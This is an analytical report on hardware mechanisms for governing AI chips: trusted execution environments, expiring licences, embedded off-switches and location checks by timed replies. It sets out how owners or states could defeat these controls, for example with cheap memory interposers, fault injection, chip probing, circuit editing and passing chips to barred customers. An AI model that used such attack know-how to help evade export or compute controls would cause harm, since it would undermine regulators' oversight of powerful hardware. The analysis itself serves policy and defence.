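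In the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer called the method worrying because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. The cryptographer expects AI to find more weaknesses in public-key cryptography, which includes signature schemes, than in the ciphers that encrypt data with a shared key.

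One result cannot establish how fast attack costs are falling, and nobody knows what a human team would have charged to find the same weakness. But the result is hard to place on scales that rank attackers by budget. In RAND's categories, one person working for 60 hours fits OC1, the lowest, but a budget of $100,000 belongs in OC3, with teams of about ten. Money, staff and time increase together in these categories, whereas an AI model lets one person buy expert work without hiring experts. A rating based on what $1 million could buy in 2024 may therefore understate what an attacker with the same budget can do now. Mythos Preview was unreleased when Anthropic published the result, so an outside company could not have bought the same 60 hours, but that will change once a comparable model goes on sale.

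AI will probably reduce the cost of developing an attack more than the cost of laboratory work on each chip. If the development cost of the laboratory attack in the example fell from $50 million to $5 million, the attack would become profitable at 1,000 chips instead of 10,000. But if each chip still cost $20,000 to unlock, the attack would be unprofitable even with free development. This is a good reason to make every chip expensive to break, as Rohlf suggests.

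Attackers may also benefit more quickly than researchers. Anthropic could check the HAWK attack by running it, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident in another of the model's results, an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher that would take too much computation to run. Someone trying to unlock a chip can usually test an idea immediately by seeing whether the chip runs.

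Defenders can use the same models, and Anthropic expects AI review to strengthen new cryptographic standards before anyone deploys them. A chip designer could spend $100,000 looking for flaws before manufacture, while it can still change the circuits. After the sale, the manufacturer can fix only the firmware, and has to get the owner to install the update.

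## Physical attacks and tamper protection

A server's owner already has access that an outside attacker would have to steal. The owner controls the operating system and the power supply, can open the case at any time, and can afford to ruin a few chips while learning how to attack the rest. Most security features in AI servers come from cloud computing, where the owner guards the building and the threat is mainly hostile software. A regulator who uses those features to govern AI is relying on them to work against the owner.

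Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the main example. They are designed to let a customer rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a cloud company's server, without the company being able to read the customer's data. The processor encrypts the data in memory and stops the server's operating system from reading it. Intel sells two versions, SGX for part of a program and TDX for a whole virtual machine. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's, for GPUs, is Confidential Computing. TEEs also produce signed reports for remote attestation, so an attack on a TEE can make those reports worthless to a regulator.

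### Five kinds of physical attack

The cheapest physical attacks target the wiring between a processor and its memory. An attacker fits a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot, and can then record or alter the traffic. Researchers used to put the price of this set-up at around $170,000, citing *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019). In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built one for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and concluded that a hobbyist could do the same. This lowers the required budget from OC3 to OC1 on RAND's scale.

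Fault attacks make a chip miscalculate at a chosen moment, so that it skips a check or reveals a key. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* describes how he and Skorobogatov induced faults in 2002 with a photographic flashgun mounted on a microscope. Companies now sell laser workstations for this purpose. A group at the Technical University of Berlin extracted encryption keys from AMD processors by changing the voltage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Another AMD Zen 'Secure Encrypted Virtualization' Vulnerability Demonstrated by Researchers*, the attack hit the small security processor that AMD had designed to protect its customers. AMD replied that the attack had little practical importance because it needed physical access to the server, but the researchers disputed this, as TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely* reported. AMD's argument does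 not apply when the suspect owns the server and therefore has physical access to it.

An attacker can also measure the power a chip draws, or the light and radio waves it gives off, all of which vary with the data it is processing. In 1998 the cryptographer Paul Kocher announced a practical way to find keys from power measurements. Every smartcard on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable, and the industry lost about two years developing countermeasures. The instruments can be cheap, and most of the cost is expert time. Skorobogatov used a light detector sold to amateur astronomers to read keys from a chip whose defences Anderson had helped to design. AI chips leak information too. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on electromagnetic leaks from Nvidia GPUs.

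Probing means opening the chip's package and reading signals from the circuits with fine needles, or reading the memory with an electron microscope. Probing stations are available second-hand. Reconstructing a smartcard's circuit in China cost about 30 cents per logic gate, or $30,000 for a typical card with 100,000 gates. At that rate, reconstructing a security processor with ten million gates would cost $3 million, which a large company could pay. Opening an AI chip is riskier, because its memory and processor share one package with dense wiring and protective layers. Gu and colleagues warn that opening one is likely to destroy the silicon. An owner of thousands of chips could accept that risk to get a key or a copy of the firmware, but not if every chip had to work afterwards.

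Circuit editing is usually the most expensive physical attack per chip. An attacker could in principle rent an ion beam, which is precise to a few tens of nanometres, and use it to disconnect a licence check. The beam's operator needs to know exactly where to cut and has to repeat the work on each chip. IOActive's figure of one to two days per chip is for a cheap microcontroller and is probably a minimum.

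The table applies this to AI servers. Its assessments are rough because most of the public evidence comes from smaller chips. It omits careless owners because they do not attempt any of these attacks.

| Attack | Main cost | Motivated company | State with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory traffic | Under $1,000 in parts | Yes | Yes |
| Inducing faults | Specialist staff and equipment | Yes, if it hires specialists | Yes |
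| Measuring power or emissions | Expert time | Probably, with a hired laboratory | Yes |
| Probing | A laboratory and some ruined chips | On a few chips | Yes, to extract secrets |
| Editing circuits | Laboratory time on every chip | On a few chips at most | Perhaps on thousands |

An attack can also move down this list, or stop requiring physical access at all. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists a 2026 paper on extracting the secret behind one AMD processor's attestation keys using software alone.

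### The attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks on memory traffic in servers, WireTap and TEE.fail, and researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published a third, Battering RAM.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, in newer servers |
| Hardware cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
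| Access | Physical access to the server | Brief physical access | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| What it exposed | Intel SGX attestation key | Data protected by SGX; AMD's attestation | Intel attestation keys; keys inside AMD virtual machines |

The WireTap figures come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* adds that extracting the key took less than 45 minutes. KU Leuven gave the price of the Battering RAM module. SecurityWeek reported that the module's designers thought a rogue cloud employee, a technician or the police could use it, or that someone could tamper with memory modules in the factory or in transit.

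All three attacks exploit the same weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. If the processor writes the same data twice to the same address, the encrypted version is the same both times, so an observer can recognise repetitions and work out what some of them mean. Earlier SGX chips for personal computers used encryption that changed with every write, but could protect only a small amount of memory. Chuang and colleagues describe the weaker method as a trade-off for increasing the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the weakness in existing processors with an update.

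TEE.fail worked on Intel machines whose attestation status was fully up to date. With an extracted key, the researchers could make any computer sign a report that identified it as a protected Intel machine. They could also pass off another computer's GPU report as their own, because Nvidia's report does not identify which virtual machine the GPU is serving, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. They could then run AI programs without protection while the user received apparent proof that a GPU was protecting those programs.

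TEE.fail did not extract a key from the GPU itself or change its firmware, so it would not unlock a chip that Petrie's licence check had stopped. But if a company had to prove that a training run used approved software inside a TEE, it could use the $1,000 attack to send reports from one compliant server while training on others.

The equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, so an insider might carry it into a data centre. Once the attack has succeeded, nobody has to reconnect the equipment. A company attacking its own servers can use bulkier equipment.

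### What the manufacturers promise

Intel (2025) said in response to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks that its memory encryption offers only limited secrecy against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. It had said the same in 2021, so it did not plan to list either attack in the public catalogue of security flaws. An optional mode on newer processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

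AMD also treats these attacks as outside its threat model. It ruled out a fix for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and it gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a group that included members of the Battering RAM team. In December 2025, AMD did release a fix for a different physical attack that might let an attacker run code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as out of scope too, but a firmware update could address it.

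Nvidia said that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs, but it had promised more in its own documents. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, lists as a goal that interposers on memory and on the link to the GPU "cannot leak data or code", and excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks and attempts to block service. The same document leaves the protection of the server's main memory to the CPU manufacturers, so Nvidia's goal depends on Intel and AMD for a protection that neither offers. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* found that Nvidia's marketing also claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

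The GPU itself is harder to attack. An H100 encrypts its traffic with the CPU so that identical data looks different each time it is sent. Each chip has a unique identity key burned in, and Nvidia destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. The GPU's memory is inside the package, where a plug-in interposer cannot reach it, although the data there is unencrypted while the GPU works on it. Gu and colleagues stress that the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's, and that anyone who compromises the protected virtual machine undermines both. They had to infer much of the design from patents and intercepted messages because Nvidia publishes few details, and a regulator trying to check the design would have the same difficulty.

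A more basic problem for governance is that the owner can turn confidential mode off. The server's management software switches it on and off for each GPU, and an H100 works normally without it. The owner can also cut the network connection or the power. None of this matters much to a cloud customer, who can refuse to send data to a GPU that doesn't produce a valid report. A regulator has no data to withhold, so it needs control over something else the owner wants, such as a licence or the next shipment of chips.

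### Moving the problem to a guarded building

The attacks of 2025 all require someone to fit a device inside the server, so a data centre can prevent them by keeping attackers out. But ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is or who manages it. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, pointed out that a user can't tell a reputable facility from "an attacker's basement".

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) adds the missing information about who manages the machine. The organisation reads a unique identifier from each of its processors, checks that the manufacturer has vouched for it, and signs a certificate containing it. When a remote user requests attestation, the user's software checks the manufacturer's report as usual, then compares the identifier in the report with the one in the organisation's certificate. A report from a machine outside the organisation won't match. Stealing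 that machine's attestation key doesn't help an attacker either, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The extra check takes about five milliseconds.

TEE Anchor works with processors from several manufacturers, and any organisation can use it. AMD already offers registered cloud companies something similar, and Intel ships a version for owners of its processors. Some blockchain services have started to accept only processors in known locations.

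Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, and leaves it responsible for its own building and suppliers. This suits a regulator who trusts a large cloud company and worries about the foreign customer renting from it. The customer never touches the server, so a $1,000 interposer is useless to it without an accomplice inside. If the regulator suspects the cloud company itself, a perfect certificate only confirms that the suspect has the machine. A government might also order a cloud company to carry out the attack. (Whether an owner could use an extracted key to lie about a chip's location is a separate problem, which belongs with location checks.)

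### The record of tamper protection

Where no trusted organisation guards the building, the device needs built-in protection. Engineers distinguish three kinds. Tamper-evident devices keep a visible trace of interference. Tamper-responding devices erase their secrets or disable themselves when they detect interference. Tamper-resistant devices are hard to interfere with. Most good products combine these protections, and Anderson describes how each has performed over about thirty years.

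Hardware security modules, which banks use to store the keys for customers' PINs, are the best-protected devices in ordinary commercial use. Early models cut power to the key memory when someone opened the lid, but a maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better makers had moved batteries and other replaceable parts outside a core set in hard epoxy. Cutting into the core would leave marks, and a guard was there to watch the engineer, but Anderson doubts that a minimum-wage guard could tell a repair from an attack.

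The most expensive modules also wrapped the core in a membrane of fine conducting tracks, so that breaking a track erased the keys. The IBM 4758, whose hardware Anderson's group never defeated, had such a membrane. Successful attacks on high-end modules have mostly targeted their software. In 2019, two researchers found a programming flaw in a Gemalto module that let them install their own firmware and download every secret it held.

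Bank cards have weaker protection because they are small and cheap. They also have no battery, so they cannot react while an attacker works on them with the power off. In 2001 Anderson knew of no technology that would keep a skilled and determined attacker out of a smartcard. By the second edition of his book in 2007, defences had improved enough that an attack could take a year, cost more than a million dollars, and still fail. In the latest edition, he thinks attackers are catching up, and expects the cost of cloning a card to fall into the tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps the thousands. Banks can tolerate this because breaking one card gives access to only one account.

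Payment terminals have a worse record. Anderson mentions models that attackers could compromise trivially, which led to counterfeit cards and altered transactions. He also says a device certified to FIPS level 3 can sometimes be defeated with a Swiss army knife. Buyers often want a certificate more than security, so manufacturers look for the laboratory with the easiest test.

Better chips helped reduce piracy of pay-television cards, but much of the improvement came from legal action against the pirates. A government can use the same combination against a company that breaks a chip control, but it can't force a rival state to comply by suing it.

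### Fitting protection to an AI server

A bank's security module contains a small computer that produces little heat. An H100 in a server draws up to 700 watts, so a server with eight of them has to get rid of more than five kilowatts of heat from the GPUs alone. A sealed enclosure would need openings for air ducts or coolant pipes, and for power and network cables, that don't give an attacker a way in. An enclosure around only the GPUs would not have stopped the attacks of 2025, which went through the CPU's memory modules.

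Tamper alarms are harder to use at this scale. If each protected chip had one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day, and each would disable a $30,000 chip until a trusted person restored its keys. Less sensitive sensors would reduce false alarms but make attacks harder to detect. Temperature is especially troublesome, since aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, and modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay arrived dead. AI servers also need repairs, so operators must either let technicians inside the tamper protection or replace whole sealed units.

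The price may be less of an obstacle. A later IBM security module costs about $2,000, or 7% of the price of an H100. This is only a rough guide, because an enclosure for an AI chip has to be larger and handle far more heat. Even at $2,000 each, enclosures for a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $200 million. Researchers have proposed enclosures of this kind, known as FlexHEG, mainly for agreements between states.

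Confidential computing also slows computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with protection on and off. Protection reduced the speed of running finished models by about 1–3% when the software was configured well, but by 30–40% with some standard settings. It reduced the speed of training on eight GPUs by 10–13%, because the GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent one another. If the same loss applied to a cluster of 100,000 chips, it would be equivalent to switching off at least 10,000 of them. A company training a leading model would therefore have a reason to leave the protection off even if it had nothing to hide. The tests did not examine whether the protection worked.

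### A base to build on, or the wrong foundation

CNAS argued in January 2024 that governments could build on security features already in AI chips, and estimated that the development would take 18 months to four years. RAND researchers were more doubtful that year. They pointed out that manufacturers had designed these features to protect cloud tenants, and that the features did not protect a chip from its owner.

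The attacks of 2025 support RAND's diagnosis, and Intel and AMD confirmed it by declining to take responsibility for attacks that use a cheap interposer. But CNAS had not claimed that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced owner, so it wanted more development and recommended starting in less adversarial settings. The H100 already has the features CNAS wanted to build on. It accepts only signed firmware and has its own identity key, and TEE.fail broke neither. The weaknesses are the memory of the CPU beside it and the owner's ability to turn the protection off. A manufacturer could change both in a new generation of servers, although stronger memory encryption would make them slower or more expensive.

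CNAS's shorter estimate ended in mid-2025, and the longer one runs until January 2028. Since the report appeared, Nvidia has extended encryption to the links between its Blackwell GPUs, AMD has patched its security processor, and Intel and Sakurai have produced ways to prove who manages a machine. These help a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's physical security. None is designed to withstand an owner who opens the chip package in a laboratory, and Petrie's plan to put the licence check into the chip's circuits is still a design. Existing features are good enough against a careless owner. Against a company, they could support a mechanism that also relies on inspections and penalties, provided it doesn't depend on secrets in the CPU's memory. If a state holds the chips, a regulator should assume that the state can extract their secrets and choose mechanisms that would still work.

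## Expiring licences and chips that stop without them

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a dead man's switch for stolen chips, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The chip must keep receiving permission to run, and it stops when that permission runs out, so a thief who blocks messages to the chip will cause it to stop. The paper rejects sending an "off" signal because the thief controls every route by which the signal could arrive, and can unplug the network cable or keep the machine in a shielded room. The regulator also may not know where the chip is.

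Engineers call a design fail-closed if it stops working when permission or a check is missing, and fail-open if it keeps working. The memory throttling that Ma and colleagues proposed is fail-open, since a chip that never receives the signal runs at full speed. A chip whose holder is unknown needs a fail-closed design, but that design also stops the chips of honest owners whose permission arrives late.

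Expiring licences are the main fail-closed proposal for AI chips. RAND researchers call the idea offline licensing, and CNAS calls the permissions operating licences and compares them to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Intel's On Demand service is similar and already on sale, charging customers to unlock functions in processors they have bought. This is good evidence that a chip can enforce a licence, but an Intel customer who cheated would only save a fee, so the service has probably faced much weaker attackers than an AI chip would.

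The regulator can attach conditions to each renewal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of renewing a licence only if snapshots of the chip's memory match the work its owner has declared. It also argues that regulators could govern well-protected chips of this kind without knowing where the chips are.

### From one-time number to shutdown

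Any licensing scheme needs a licence, a meter that measures use, and some way to restrict the chip when the licence runs out. The 2025 off-switch design puts all three into a small circuit called a security block, which works as follows:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, known as a nonce, for a single use.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number with its private key. The signed number is the licence.
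4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and checks that the licence matches the number it generated.
5. If both checks succeed, the block raises its usage allowance by a set amount.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one.
7. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, and the chip halts.

The one-time number stops an owner from reusing an old licence, because an old licence matches only an old number. A footnote in the paper estimates the chance that a new number happens to match one the authority has already approved. It assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day for five years, and gives a total of 36 × 10^12 licences, but those figures multiply to 3.65 × 10^12. The printed total would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip, a number the paper uses elsewhere.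 A match is very unlikely with either total, because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible numbers. The chance is about 1 in 10^25 with the printed total and 1 in 10^26 with the corrected one.

That estimate assumes the numbers are random. An attacker who could make the generator repeat numbers could reuse old licences, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness. Some blocks could count their licences in permanent memory instead of using random numbers. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits of permanent memory.

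A 30-day licence gives a diverted chip at most 30 days of use. If the chip would otherwise last five years, that is 1.6% of its working life, or about $500 of a $30,000 chip's value. In the 2025 design the thief may get no use from it, because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and moving a chip normally means unplugging it. A large theft could still matter, because 10,000 stolen chips running for 30 days would do as much work as a developer's 100,000 chips do in three days.

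### Three versions of the licence

Petrie's 2024 firmware design is meant for existing chips. Each licence carries a serial number, and the chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than that of the last one used. The two chip features Petrie lists as highly important are secure boot with its version counter and memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't easily rewrite. The chip records its used licences in that memory, so an owner who could restore an earlier record could use one licence forever.

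Petrie thinks the H100 has both features but could not find out how much of that memory is free. Chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 60 spare bits could run on 30-day licences for about five years, but on weekly licences for only 14 months. Restarts would use up the memory faster, because the chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. A chip without enough memory could request permission every time it starts, using a random number as in the later design.

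Three further features are useful but less important: attestation that the owner has used its licences and isn't saving them up, several meters that the chip can compare to detect tampering, and packaging that shows traces of interference. Petrie estimated that a chip maker could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. This would probably be simpler than building Nvidia's mining limiter, since the chip would not have to recognise what kind of job it was running. But the limiter's history shows how quickly one mistake or shared exploit can undo a software restriction.

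*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, RAND, 2024) sets out a version that slows the chip instead of stopping it completely. As Ansari describes the scheme, a GPU whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its computing performance, so 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 100. Even the 450,000 chips that smugglers reportedly took into China in 2024 and 2025 would have done the work of only 4,500. Someone who wanted the equivalent of 10,000 working chips would have to obtain a million and connect them all. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) allows either a shutdown or a severe slowdown.

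A slowdown does less harm to honest owners, who might still be able to save their work or diagnose the fault, and it gives up little security if the limit holds. O'Gara and colleagues report that the RAND researchers also considered metering quantities other than time, such as arithmetic operations, energy, or data moved to and from memory. H100s already count many of these. Ansari considers those counters the weakest basis for a licence against a hostile owner, because they are accessible through firmware and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

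The embedded off-switches of 2025 need new chips. An attacker must defeat thousands of checks, spread among the circuits that do the computing, instead of the single check in the firmware design. Each check controls a simple function that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie names two attackers for this design. The main one is a non-state project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise that wants to secretly unlock chips in large numbers. It hides as a company would, but has the budget of RAND's highest category, OC5. A design that stopped it would stop almost any company. In the second, which Petrie calls the "ambitious" threat model, a state that has the chips openly tries to unlock them. The state may have helped design or make the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

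Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, which is only 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks reverse the attacker's usual advantage of having to find only one weak point, because the attacker has to defeat block after block without damaging the circuits beside them.

A rough calculation shows how much this could help. If the $1 billion project spent $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, it could rent an ion beam for about 1,000 hours per chip, or six minutes for each of the chip's 10,000 blocks. Finishing all the chips in a year would take more than 1,100 machines running day and night, which would be very hard to hide. Rented machines may also be too coarse, since the newest chips have features smaller than most ion beams can resolve.

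The attacker must also avoid breaking the chip. If each edit has a 99.9% chance of leaving the neighbouring circuits intact, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive 10,000 edits. One passage in the paper implies that disabling a majority of the blocks might be enough. About one chip in 150 would then survive, which is still far too few for an attacker who needs 10,000 working chips.

These calculations apply only to attacks that deal with the blocks one at a time. If all 10,000 blocks had the same design, a single flaw in the licence check could open every block on every chip. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each chip, with different cryptography, so that an attacker who broke one kind would still face the others. Some would use signature schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, some would use shared secret keys, and some would use no cryptography at all. This seems a sensible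 precaution after HAWK, but each extra design is another possible source of faults that could stop legitimate chips.

Designers would also check that every route through the chip passes several blocks, so that an attacker can't write programs that avoid them. Blocks would check their licences at random moments and cancel their allowance if they detected interference, which would make it harder to induce the same fault in thousands of blocks at once. Inspectors would take apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes made in the factory.

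Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors is a tight budget for circuits that have to survive attack. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that each block would need circuits that take the same time whatever data they handle, random masking to disguise their power use, and detectors for induced faults. Petrie's own figures support this. The smallest signature checker Petrie cites has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, which leaves only 4,000 for everything else in the block.

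However, part of the objection does not apply to the main design, because its blocks only check signatures and so have no secret key for constant timing and masking to protect. Those defences matter for the variants that store secrets, while fault detectors matter for every version. If hardening made each block ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of an H100, which is a real cost for a chip maker but perhaps an acceptable one. The designer could instead keep to 0.5% and use 1,000 larger blocks, but the $1 billion project could then spend an hour on each block instead of six minutes. So meeting the objection would probably make the design more expensive or somewhat weaker, without ruling it out.

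Nobody has publicly shown that the design works on a physical chip. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as requiring research and development, the rating for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype.

### How long a licence should last

A short licence limits what a thief can gain and lets a regulator halt AI work sooner in an emergency, but it leaves honest owners more exposed when the licensing system breaks down. The table compares a theft of 10,000 chips with a three-day failure of the licensing service for an honest owner of 100,000 chips. It assumes the owner's licences expire at evenly spaced times and the owner renews each one only when it runs out. A chip-day is one chip working for one day.

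| Licence length | Most the thief can gain | What the honest owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 chip-days | 250,000 chip-days |
| 7 days | 70,000 chip-days | About 64,000 chip-days |
| 30 days | 300,000 chip-days | 15,000 chip-days |
| 90 days | 900,000 chip-days | 5,000 chip-days |

The owner can do much better by renewing early. If a chip topped up its allowance every day to a limit of 30 days, the owner would lose nothing in any outage shorter than 29 days, and a thief would still get at most 30 days of use. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

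Early renewal doesn't help if the power fails too, because chips with embedded off-switches restart with no allowance. A data centre that lost both its power and its connection would stay down until someone carried the chips' new numbers to the authority and brought licences back. With 10,000 blocks per chip, those numbers would take up about 160 kilobytes per chip, or 16 gigabytes for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Operators who keep their machines off the internet to protect their models may not want to let that much random-looking data out, since a thief could hide stolen information in it.

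The worst outage would occur if the authority lost every copy of its private key, because no chip that depended on that key could ever get another licence. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each copy is another that a thief could steal.

Some designs try to limit the effect of a missing licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that could require a licence only for computations above a certain size. It also discusses a list of permitted workloads that nobody could revoke. A hospital's chips could then keep running an approved model through an outage. The system would fail open for permitted work and fail closed for the rest, so its security would depend on whether an attacker could disguise a large job as many small ones.

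The same processor would block the chip unless the chip regularly installed updates, for example every three months. The authority could shorten or lengthen that interval, but a shorter one would take effect only when a chip received it. A chip that already had three months' permission would keep it, so the authority couldn't withdraw that permission in an emergency.

### Chips already sold

None of this affects a chip that has no licence check. Embedded off-switches can't be added after manufacture. Petrie expects new hardware to take years to design and make, and even longer to replace the hardware already in use. CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development. Ansari cites another four years for chips with such mechanisms to become widespread enough.

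The firmware design could reach older chips, but only if their owners install it. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of buying more chips, and that manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These measures would work on a company that wants to remain a customer, but a smuggler has no warranty to lose and little reason to install an update meant to disable smuggled chips.

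Rohlf considers this gap fatal, arguing that unless every chip powerful enough to fall under the export rules has the mechanism, there is "no protection at all", because an adversary will use chips without it. That is too strong if the older chips are scarce or out of date. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a licence check from now on, chips without one would provide half the total after ten months and an eighth after 30. But the older chips would still exist, and a project that needed only 10,000 could probably find them. An expiring licence would therefore restrict the largest future training runs more than runs of a size that is already possible.

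Delay widens the gap, and current policy focuses on detecting violations rather than on chips that stop working without a licence. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) list ten checks that they think exporters, auditors or officials could put in place within about a year. None is an expiring licence, and all ten are designed to detect violations and leave enforcement to investigators. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires cloud companies outside the United States to run its verification tool and accept inspections. The Chip Security Act would not change the focus on detection, because it excludes kill switches.

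### The verdict for each attacker

| Attacker | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|
| Careless owner | Works once the owner installs the update | Works on new chips |
| Motivated company | Works until someone finds a flaw that others can reuse | Probably works, unless the company deceives the authority |
| State with physical access | Fails | Unproven, but may cause a long delay |

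An expiring licence works best against careless owners, because an owner who forgets to renew it has to do so before the chips will run again. The main danger is to the owner, who could lose days of work over a missed renewal, so the authority would need to automate renewals and give plenty of warning.

A state that holds the chips should be able to defeat the firmware version, because it needs only one flaw and can refuse any update that would repair it. Embedded off-switches would be much harder to defeat. With 100 ion beams and six minutes per block, unlocking 10,000 chips would take about 11 years, and the chips would be long out of date by then. But a hidden change made in the factory or a secret weakness in the signature scheme could remove most of that delay, so the verdict is only "unproven". CNAS suggested starting with firmware licences as an extra precaution on exports to places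 with a high risk of diversion, which is reasonable if the licences aren't relied on to stop a government.

A company's cheapest attack may be to lie about who has the chip, without tampering with it. The authority receives a one-time number and returns a licence, and neither shows where the chip is or who is using it. A company could therefore buy chips legally, pass them to a barred customer, and keep requesting licences as if the chips were still in its own data centre. The customer would send the numbers to the company, and the company would send back genuine licences. Petrie (2024) recognises that smugglers could do this through false applications, and relies on inspectors to discover that the chips are missing. The licence still helps, because the company has to repeat the lie at every renewal and the authority can cut the chips off as soon as it learns the truth, but the customer can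 use them normally until then.

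## Checking where a chip is

To catch a company that has passed its licensed chips to a barred customer abroad, a regulator needs to know where the chips are. A chip's internet address is poor evidence, since anyone can route traffic through a machine in another country. Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a trusted server. The company can't change how fast a signal can travel, so this time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

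### What a timed reply proves

The regulator or the chip maker sets up servers, called landmarks, at sites it has confirmed. A landmark sends the chip a random number and times how long the reply takes. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it straight back. The landmark then checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer recorded for that chip. A valid signature shows that the reply came from whoever holds the key, and because the number is random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.

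Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a signal takes *t* milliseconds to reach a chip and return, the chip is at most 100 × *t* km away. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but not in Shenzhen, the Chinese electronics hub, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

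| Round trip to Singapore | Greatest possible distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | Singapore, or just over the border in Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | Also Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra |
| 26 milliseconds | 2,600 km | Anywhere as far away as Shenzhen |

The chip is usually much closer than the bound suggests, because cables bend, and routers and signing take time. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the bound. IAPS puts the accuracy of such methods at anywhere from 10 km to 1,000 km. That can be enough for an export regulator, who often needs to know only that a chip isn't in a restricted country. IAPS treats this as a separate and easier problem than locating a chip that could be anywhere.

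How fast a chip must reply depends on the distance between the landmark and the place being ruled out. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply to a landmark in Singapore within about 19 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't in Hainan. Seoul is only about 350 km from the nearest part of China, so a chip there must reply within about 3.5 milliseconds. A regulator would therefore need landmarks close to the data centres in some countries but could use fewer in others.

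IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, or less than $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s.

### What the owner can do about the delay

Careless owners are easy to catch. If a firm moves its servers to another country and forgets to report the move, the servers will still answer pings, but the replies will take longer.

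A company that deliberately moves its chips to Shenzhen can't make the replies arrive sooner than the distance allows. Putting a fast computer in Singapore to receive the challenge doesn't help, because the key is in Shenzhen and the message still has to travel there and back. IAPS warns about dark fibre, which is spare cable that avoids the congestion of the public internet. Dark fibre could mislead a regulator who had estimated distances from ordinary internet speeds, but signals in it still can't exceed 200 km per millisecond. Radio and laser signals sent through air can, because light travels about 50% faster in air than in glass. A cautious regulator could allow for this by assuming 150 km of distance for each millisecond of round-trip time, instead of 100. The 5-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 750 km of Singapore, which still rules out Shenzhen.

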